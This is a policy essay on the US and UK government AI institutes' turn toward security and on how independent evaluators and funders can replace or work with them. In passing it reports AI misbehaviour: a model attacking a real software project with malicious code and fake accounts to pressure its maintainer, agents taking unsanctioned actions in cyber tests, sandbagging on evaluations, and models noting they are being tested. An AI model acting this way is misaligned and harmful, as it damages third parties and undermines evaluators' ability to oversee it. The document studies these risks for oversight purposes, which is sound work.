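# How independent AI safety organizations can respond to the security turn of government AI institutes

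## How the US and UK institutes turned towards security

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies the harm they could do. Its staff give a model tasks such as breaking into a simulated company network or answering questions about dangerous pathogens, try to get around the safeguards meant to make it refuse harmful requests, and report what they find to the developer and other parts of government. They also write guidance on how to test models. If a company cooperates, the institute can run a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its public release, while the company can still fix problems or hold the model back.

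According to Wikipedia's article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, the British government started a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute the same month. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and remains there under another name.

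Neither institute could require developers to hand over a model. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) recounts that the Biden White House obtained promises from leading developers in 2023 to test their systems before release. The British institute also works with developers on a voluntary basis. Access, which covers everything an evaluator gets to see and use (unreleased models, versions without safeguards, internal documents, staff), has therefore depended on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the British institute its new models to test. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

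People who work on AI safety mainly fear two kinds of catastrophe. Someone could use a model to kill many people, for example with a biological weapon, or AI systems could act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot reliably stop, which the field calls loss of control. Catastrophe governance is the testing, rules and institutions meant to prevent harms on that scale, and the US and UK institutes were their governments' main offices for testing. In 2025 both governments narrowed the stated purpose of their institutes to threats such as cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign adversaries. This security focus readily covers deliberate misuse, but loss of control fits it less well because it can happen without an attacker.

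How nonprofits and funders who care about these risks should respond depends largely on what changed. If a government renames an institute but its staff keep running the same tests, outsiders have little to respond to. If officials drop a risk from the institute's work, someone else has to test for it and will need money and access. If the institute keeps testing but keeps the results secret, paying someone to repeat the tests may be wasteful, but people outside government who could act on the findings no longer get them. All three changes have happened to some degree since February 2025, more so in the US than in the UK.

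### The two renamings of 2025

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name reflected a focus on serious AI risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. These all involve people misusing AI, and they do not include loss of control. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth.

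Most of the topics that the UK institute dropped involve real harms, but few people would call them catastrophic. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop bias and free speech. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* treated chatbot misinformation and the wider effects of AI on society as "safety" topics that the new name doesn't cover.

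Kyle maintained that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament in a written statement (Hansard, 2025) that the team had always had these priorities. A minister could be expected to say this, but later evidence mostly supports him. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* page gives the mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which is broad enough to include loss of control and does not mention security. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government, and it still publishes its research. In July 2026 it released its own test results on the hacking abilities of two Chinese models. The British change therefore seems to consist of a new name, an additional team for crime, and the loss of some topics that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

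The American renaming went further, though it might not have. In May 2025 Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described a draft plan that kept the word "safety" and left the agency with largely the same responsibilities. What Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3 was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had hidden behind national security for too long, and gave the center a list of jobs:

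- to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and to help companies write voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and to look for backdoors and foreign influence in the latter;
- to work with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests;
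- to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The center was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not mention loss of control, and it is unclear whether the wording excludes it. "Such as" leaves room for other risks, but "demonstrable" seems to exclude any that testers cannot yet show in a working system, and in mid-2025 many people would have said this of loss of control. By November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described mounting reports about out-of-control AI agents. A director who wanted to test for loss of control could now argue that the mandate allows it. The center also had the expertise, since its head of AI safety in July 2026 was Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI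 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

The center's mandate, meaning its tasks and powers, comes from an executive instruction, not a law. Lutnick wrote the list of tasks, and he or a later commerce secretary can rewrite it. That is why a bill to establish the center in law, covered in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), was already moving through a House committee in June 2026.

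### Testing agreements and the executive order

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers it had agreements with to five. Anthropic and OpenAI had first made theirs in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that these were still running on updated terms. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, put the number of completed evaluations at more than 40, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part.

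This was better access than most outsiders could hope for, and it did not depend on the center having "safety" in its name. But later in May, the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Visitors first got an error message and then a redirect to the center's home page, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

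Meanwhile the White House was drafting its own testing scheme. CyberScoop reported that the draft would have given agencies 90 days to examine new models, and that President Trump postponed the signing hours before it was due. On June 2 Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it concerns defending government computers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are in charge of Section 3, which deals with new models. They had 60 days to set up the following.

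The first part is a classified benchmarking process that tests how good a model is at hacking. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides which models cross it. The second part is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and then help the government choose those partners. The public may get the model later still. The order expressly creates no license or permit.

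Two features of the order matter for catastrophic risk. The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would not meet the threshold even if it could help someone make a pathogen or tended to slip its developers' control. The order also doesn't name the center, though the three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials. Biology and chemistry remain on the center's June 2025 list, so on paper its task did not shrink, but a better-connected group took up the cyber part. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing the Wall Street Journal, noted that some officials complained the group would duplicate the center's work.

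There is a sensible reason to classify such a benchmark, since an adversary who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this but argues that the secrecy goes too far, because the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives Congress's own auditors no role, and leaves outside researchers unable to learn where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it evenly. The worry about outside access was borne out in the autumn, when the administration declined to hand over key documents on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for documents on the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September.

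### What the center stopped publishing

A week after the order, on June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop issuing public reports on the models it reviewed. According to Gizmodo's summary, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testing inside government was to continue, and two sources told Transformer in July that it had (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). Members of Congress from both parties sent letters in response to the halt to public reports, the first from the Republican senator Budd (2026) on June 26.

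The Journal described the halt as a pause while agencies implemented the executive order. The order's 60-day deadline for the testing framework passed on August 1. In November, ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

That description needs a qualification, because at least two model assessments came out after June 9. On July 17 the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It summarizes CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The testers judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and roughly level overall with an OpenAI model from December 2025. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards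 did.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute, followed six days later and covered a newer Chinese model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. On a set of 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to get these figures, so the center clearly had results on those models. It published the results as group averages, for comparison, and drew no conclusions about any individual American model.

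In practice, the halt applied to reports about American models, and the center could still publish on Chinese ones, at least into the summer. But Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained in August that it no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, though the administration's own AI Action Plan had asked for such research. The halt was also less of a break with the past than it might seem, since the two earlier reports that Budd cited as examples of the center's public work, from September 2025 and May 2026, were also about Chinese models, made by DeepSeek. Still, the models most likely to create a new catastrophic risk are the most capable ones, and by the center's own figures, those are American.

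### Directors, money and a line to the White House

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026 and was out four days later, which Transformer and others attributed partly to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but according to one report in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also served as the center's acting head.

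This has probably cost the center influence. The government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, apparently only days after the center had tested Mythos. But Transformer found that the center's evaluations had little to do with the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. The White House also left the center out when it named the agencies behind Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software flaws.

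The center also has little money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million* reported the same amount for the center's first funding in March 2024. The think tank IFP puts the center's 2026 operating budget higher, at $15 million. Transformer attributes the difference to a government technology fund, which lent the center another $10 million, spread over two years. Transformer also reports that the British institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. Both funding ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

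In autumn 2026 CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the government in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Talking Points Memo, *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's "AI" to "SI" during a nationwide halt to flights. This time, almost nothing changed at the center except the name. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" for "AI", and the three demonstrable risks are the same.

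A less public change may matter more, which is that the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press in November. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the evidence is thin and the terms are unknown. Some people welcomed the news because they thought a small office might gain standing, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Critics feared that officials would soften or bury findings to suit technology companies, which Trump was then asking to police themselves under a voluntary pact.

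The publication halt makes it even harder to tell who is right. When an institute publishes its tests of a model, other researchers can compare them with the developer's claims and with what happens after release. Because the reports on American models are withheld, nobody outside government can check whether the White House has changed a finding, or whether the finding reached anyone with the power to act on it.

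## What the institutes supplied and how to judge a replacement

Outsiders could take over some of the institutes' jobs much more easily than others. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes into research, standards and cooperation, all built around safety evaluations. Those categories are too broad for deciding what to replace. More specifically, the institutes supplied tests of unreleased models, tests that need classified knowledge, public findings, measurement standards, advice to ministers, and links with foreign institutes.

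### Who else could do each job

Testing a model before its release requires the developer's permission, unless a law overrides it. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting loss of control from openly available information, no other independent body has matched the British institute's access to unreleased models. The institute got that access through trust. A nonprofit could in principle earn the same trust, but it can never order a company to hand over a model.

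The US and UK institutes cannot do that either, but the EU can. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its source code, and any access that the developer's employees have. They can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the EU's AI Act. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing and use its legal powers to make the developer cooperate with them.

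Some tests require knowledge that governments keep secret. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes it hard for a private company to judge alone whether its model gives any away. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, spent a year probing Anthropic's models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, at a classification level the company's staff could see, and Anthropic used it to build a filter. In preliminary tests on artificial conversations, the filter caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones. In real use, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East.

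No nonprofit could have written that list, but it came from the nuclear agency, not the US center. Much of what the center offers here is coordination. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that the center's taskforce on national security risks had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Those agencies would keep their expertise if the center closed. Tests for loss of control seem to need much less classified material, because they examine how a model behaves rather than how to build a weapon.

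An outside evaluator can publish findings without any state power, unless it signed away that right in exchange for access, though its reports lack official standing. The value comes partly from publishing repeatedly. In the British institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, no model showed harmful spontaneous behavior, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By October 2026, the institute was publishing an explanation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized attack. Some details should stay private whoever does the testing. The Canadian institute, whose advice appears in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), wants evaluators to share as much as they can about their methods but withhold dangerous datasets and successful ways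 around safeguards.

Measurement standards already have several suppliers, though only a state can make a standard binding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) covers automated tests, from multiple-choice questions to open-ended tasks that need a marking scheme, but not how to build a test. NIST also has a new platform, separate from the center's model reports, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The British institute's testing software, Inspect, is open source, so outsiders can keep using it whatever happens to the institute.

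The institutes have a standing relationship with people in government. A minister told a UK Parliament committee that the British institute often speaks to the communications regulator, Ofcom, to help Ofcom use its powers well. The institute can be hard to reach, however. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation.

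Nonprofits have some access to the international network, since civil society groups joined its 2026 meeting in Seoul. But they would struggle to get secrets that governments share with each other. The US center also has the job of arguing against foreign AI rules, which few safety nonprofits would want to take over.

### The Oxford Martin criteria

Outsiders therefore mainly lack access to secrets and legal force, but public bodies might still be the better choice for other work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a way to decide who should design which tests. Running a test and interpreting its results are separate jobs from designing it, though the people who do them may need to know how it was designed.

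The memo announces nine criteria, but its numbered lists contain eight. Four concern the risk:

- what specialist knowledge the test needs, such as virology;
- whether designing it requires classified information and security clearances;
- how urgent it is, since a near-term danger favors whoever can work fastest;
- how much preventing the harm matters, since high stakes call for test designers with no competing interests.

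The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the designers need;
- what the test costs to develop, including expert time and computing power;
- what technical skill it takes;
- how easily a public body could verify that it works.

A government first asks who can design the test, then which of those candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough given the stakes. If a capable designer has a conflict of interest, the government also asks whether it would notice a test that didn't work.

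Of the three cases the memo works through, it assigns only one to public bodies themselves, which is testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon. That test requires deep access to the model and may need classified information. The memo assigns a study of whether a model helps people toward a biological weapon using unclassified information to outsiders with public funding, and suggests that the government might also require AI companies to develop tests that it can verify. It takes the same approach to black-box tests of cyber misuse.

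None of the cases is about loss of control. By the same criteria, outsiders look well placed to design tests for it, because the work probably needs few secrets and AI companies have an obvious conflict of interest. The main obstacle would be access to the models. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that deception, for example, is hard to assess without methods that target a particular model's inner workings.

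### Four links between a test and a decision

A replacement could do one of these jobs well and still prevent nothing. For a test to help prevent a catastrophe, someone has to test for the risk, the test has to detect it, the finding has to reach someone able to act, and that person has to act. The chance of all four is a product:

chance of testing × chance of detection × chance of reaching someone × chance of action

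Each number assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If any of them is zero, so is the total.

Disaster planners treat warnings in much the same way. *Early warning system* (2017), a definition from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), lists knowledge of the risk, detection, communication and preparedness to respond, and notes that a failure in one can make the whole system fail.

A narrower mandate makes testing for loss of control less likely, though it doesn't necessarily rule it out. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes 122 runs of cyber tests that the British institute carried out in July 2026. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents and found no resulting harm in the real world. It was testing hacking ability, but the results also gave it some evidence about loss of control.

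Whether testers find a dangerous capability depends on how hard they look. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the change of name, describes tiered testing. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they turn up something concerning, staff spend another week or two on manual tests, and in serious cases bring in experts for several weeks. This saves time, but if the automated tests miss a danger, nobody may look any further. The institute also admitted that its tests were far from revealing everything a determined user could get a model to do.

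The American halt on publication weakens the third link, and the fourth can fail even when the first three hold. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister confirmed that the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. A peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister didn't address that claim directly, but said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves.

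So the chance that someone acts on a finding depends on who gets it. A developer can fix a model or hold it back, while a government with no power over the release can still help people prepare. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator with more power, including the power to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

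### A worked example

Suppose a new model does tend to evade its developer's control. The numbers below are invented, and I know of no data good enough to estimate the real ones.

| Link | Security-focused institute | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tests for loss of control | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The test detects it | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The finding reaches someone able to act | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| That person acts | 0.5 | 0.3 |
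| All four happen | 0.021 | 0.081 |

The institute in this example has good access and influence with officials, but it seldom looks for loss of control and keeps most findings secret. The evaluator looks more often and publishes what it finds, but has slightly worse access and less influence. Their probabilities of failure are 0.979 and 0.919, so if the failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.979 × 0.919), or about 0.10.

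Adding 0.1 to the lowest of the four numbers raises the total most, because the other three multiply it. The institute's lowest number is testing, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts the institute's total from 0.021 to about 0.032, whereas adding 0.1 to detection lifts it only to 0.024. The evaluator's lowest number is action, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts the evaluator's total from 0.081 to 0.108, a gain larger than the institute's original total.

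The weakest link may be weak because it is hard to change, so it isn't always the best one to fund. A funder can pay for more testers but can't make a minister listen to their findings. It may be cheaper to choose tests with the last two links in mind. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the French institute advises evaluators who are short of resources to work out first what decision a test will inform, who will make that decision, and which results would change it.

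The two bodies could also help each other. If the evaluator took its findings to the officials who trust the institute, and those officials acted on them half the time, its total would rise to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135, which is more than the two bodies manage working separately.

The figure of 0.10 is probably too high, though, because the two bodies would share some blind spots. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research showing that people can prompt or train models to hide particular capabilities this way. If there is a 30% chance that the model behaves well in every test that either body knows how to run, and the table describes only the remaining cases, the combined total falls to 0.07. Adding more evaluators with the same methods would help a little, but no number of them could raise the total above 0.7.

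This is a reason to fund different kinds of tests. Common standards and shared software let people compare results, but they may also lead everyone to miss the same thing. The other links can also fail together, since a developer can refuse access to both bodies and a minister can ignore both reports.

### Durability and counterfactual value

The chain describes a replacement at one moment, but a funder also needs to know whether the replacement would survive a change of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the British institute, and Labour kept funding it. The US center also survived a change of government, but the new administration rewrote its tasks, so a body can outlive an election and still become less useful. If an arrangement worth 0.10 has an even chance of closing after the next election, its expected value from then on is 0.05. Founders Pledge, a charity that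 advises donors, separates capacity from durability in a similar way.

A law would usually protect an institute better than a minister's instruction would. In August 2026, Britain's AI minister defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek. Outside evaluators are less exposed to elections, but they can lose a donor or a developer's cooperation. In January 2025, a month before the British renaming, Thurnherr and colleagues worried that public institutes could become a "single point of failure" if their budgets shrank, and recommended a range of evaluators with different funding sources.

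The other test is counterfactual value, which is whether the work would have happened without the funder's money. The AI Security Institute applied a version of this test to itself when it favored areas where government had special expertise and where it would not duplicate others' work. In the worked example, adding the evaluator to the institute raises the total from 0.021 to 0.10, a gain of about 0.08. A donor can claim the whole gain only if nobody else would have funded the evaluator. If there was a 60% chance that someone else would have, the donor's expected contribution is about 0.03.

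These two tests can conflict. An evaluator with many willing backers will probably last, but one more donor adds little. A donor makes much more difference by funding an evaluator that nobody else will fund, but that evaluator may close when the donor leaves.

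## Working with the institutes on security terms

An organization that worries about catastrophic risks can help a government institute rather than replace it. It can help test whatever the government now wants tested, and try to get some work on loss of control done along the way. Both institutes are open to this. NIST lists voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators among the US center's tasks, and the British institute gives research grants.

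Outsiders have six main ways in.

| Channel | What the outsider gives | What it gets | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium membership | Staff time, expertise | Contact with officials and other members | The government for its guidance, members for their own work |
| Research agreement | Staff, software, data | Government experts, and a government user for the results | Depends on the terms |
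| Job or secondment | A skilled person | Some influence over secret work | The government |
| Reply to a request for comments | A few days of writing | A chance to change official guidance | The outsider can publish its reply |
| Benchmark or data format | A finished tool | Official use of the tool | Each side for its own results |
| Grant | Research | Money, sometimes computing power | Usually the researcher |

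### What the channels are worth

The consortium is probably the least useful. NIST started it in 2024 with more than 200 members, including METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. With so many members, no single nonprofit has much say.

Anyone can reply to a request for comments, and doing so takes little effort. In a reply to the center about AI models for chemistry and biology, EBRC (2024), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, suggested adding tests of such models to Inspect, the British institute's testing software. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is now inviting comments, until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Uplift tests suit misuse better than loss of control, because they measure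 what a person can do with a model, and a model that escapes its developer's control may have no user. But NIST wrote in an earlier draft, on benchmark tests, that the center expected to produce guidance on further types of evaluation. A safety group could use its reply to ask for loss of control to come next, though officials are free to ignore the request.

A person working inside an institute can do more. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) describes the center's search for employees, guest researchers and nonprofit partners to help with 17 tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan. Possible projects included probing models' safeguards, measuring cyber and biological risks, and looking for political bias in foreign models. Loss of control was not among them, though a project on better ways to measure AI performance could leave room for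 it. Someone working at the center might notice early that it had dropped a test or that no one had acted on a finding. They usually couldn't tell anyone outside, so a nonprofit that lends a researcher may learn less than it hoped. The job may also be short; Collin Burns was director for only four days.

A research agreement, called a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in the United States, ties the two sides more closely. Under a CRADA, the agency can by law contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money, so a nonprofit has to find its own funding. The agency can also keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years.

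The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two are studying how to run a test when the model, the data or the test questions must stay secret. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets an outsider send code to wherever the secret material is kept, and the owner releases only the results that both sides agreed on. If this worked well, a nonprofit could test a model that it isn't allowed to hold, or use a government test that it isn't allowed to read. That would remove one common reason for refusing access, but the owner could still refuse.

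Outsiders can also supply tests, for example to NIST's new platform for grading models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency planned to accept only a limited number of outside evaluation tasks in the first phase and more later. A nonprofit with a good test of loss of control could therefore offer it.

Organizations can contribute something as small as a file format. Evaluators save their scores in dozens of incompatible ways, and results on nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents a common format from the EvalEval Coalition, whose project leaders include researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich. The US center has adopted the format. A full record shows who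 ran a test, the model and settings they used, and how to read the score. A converter automatically puts results from Inspect into the format.

The coalition gains some influence over what government testers write down, and results will be easier to compare later. The coalition also runs a public database from which nobody can delete a record. That would be valuable if the center uploaded its tests of American models, since the Commerce Department has already removed one announcement from its website. But the center can use the format internally and upload nothing. The format also only partially handles tests with several interacting agents, which include some of the more interesting tests for loss of control.

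### DualChem

The best American example of a finished collaboration comes from Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for businesses and governments. Scale signed a research agreement with the center in February 2025, and the first result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Government experts then helped set the scope and question categories.

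DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory work, such as designing a molecule or purifying a product. Each could come from an honest chemist or from someone who wants to do harm. Many earlier tests used openly harmful requests, which give a model an obvious reason to refuse. Scale tested more than 30 leading models, which averaged about half right, and the best scored about 67%. Sehwag (2026) also reported in *Introducing DualChem* that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one.

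That is a sizable gain, but it's hard to say how dangerous it is. Sehwag told FedScoop the team wanted to know how much a complete novice would gain, but the participants already knew some chemistry, so the result doesn't show this. With help, the participants scored about as well as the average model did alone. If the two sets of questions were similar, they may mostly have copied the model's answers. Answering questions correctly is also much easier than making a chemical weapon.

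The results on safeguards are more worrying. Models often identified a question as dual-use, meaning the answer could serve good or bad ends, and then answered it anyway. Whether a model identified a risk had little to do with whether it refused. The models' assessments of how serious a question was also differed from the experts'. Developers could use these results to improve their models' refusals, and governments could use them when deciding which model to buy.

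The partnership did substantive work on one kind of mass-casualty misuse and nothing on loss of control. The government picked the topic, so a nonprofit that signs a similar agreement should expect to work on the government's priorities first.

### Whether partners can publish what the center can't

Scale published its findings more than four months into the center's publication halt, in a paper and a blog post that links to the models' scores. The 30 or so models very likely included American ones. So a partner can publish some things that the center can't, at least if the partner runs the tests itself.

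This probably doesn't extend to the center's most valuable results, which come from the unreleased models that developers lend it. A partner who saw those results would almost certainly have to keep them secret. When FedScoop asked about Scale's other work with the center, Max Fenkell, who runs policy at Scale, said the company couldn't share details.

Scale also keeps the benchmark's data private. Fenkell's reason is that models do misleadingly well on widely available tests because they have in effect seen the answers. This is sensible, but it makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

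The hope of future work or funding is another, softer limit. Fenkell said that interpreting the report and deciding policy were up to the government, and that Scale could build such tests in any field officials cared about. A company that wants more of this work has a reason not to embarrass the officials who might request it, and a nonprofit that hopes to renew a grant or an agreement is in much the same position.

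Another government may be the most effective publisher of results on American models. The British institute works with the US center, tests many of the same companies' models, and doesn't take orders from the White House.

### What the British institute did under its new name

The British institute does not appear to have done less work on loss of control since it took on a security label in February 2025, which suggests that the label alone does not push such work out.

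In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on alignment. The fund began with about £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. Its backers included the Canadian institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, that the total had reached £27 million, and that the first round would pay for about 60 projects in eight countries. Nearly all the research topics concern loss of control. They range from complexity theory and game theory to interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it.

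The institute also works with METR and helps to fund it, which is hard to explain as work on crime or foreign adversaries.

The strongest evidence comes from *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October 2026. In a cyber test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. The test conditions were unusually permissive because the testers had left internet access on and disabled the model's cyber safeguards.

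The researchers then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. In case it had thought the target was part of the exercise, they told it that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

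This security test turned into research on loss of control. Some of that was luck, because a test on a sealed network could not have produced an attack on a real project. But the institute also had staff who could investigate the behavior and permission to publish its findings about a named American model.

The institute published more such results on December 1, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the institute judged that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities.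 Such a finding is useful to defenders. It is also useful to people who worry about loss of control, because a model that can break into a well-protected network might also be able to escape from one.

### The American record

The US center has published more than the June halt might suggest. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged that model, released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. According to NIST, the center also agreed to help the government's purchasing agency test AI systems before buying them, and it reviewed how companies monitor AI systems already in use. The purchasing agreement deserves more attention than it has had because it connects testing to a decision that officials must make anyway.

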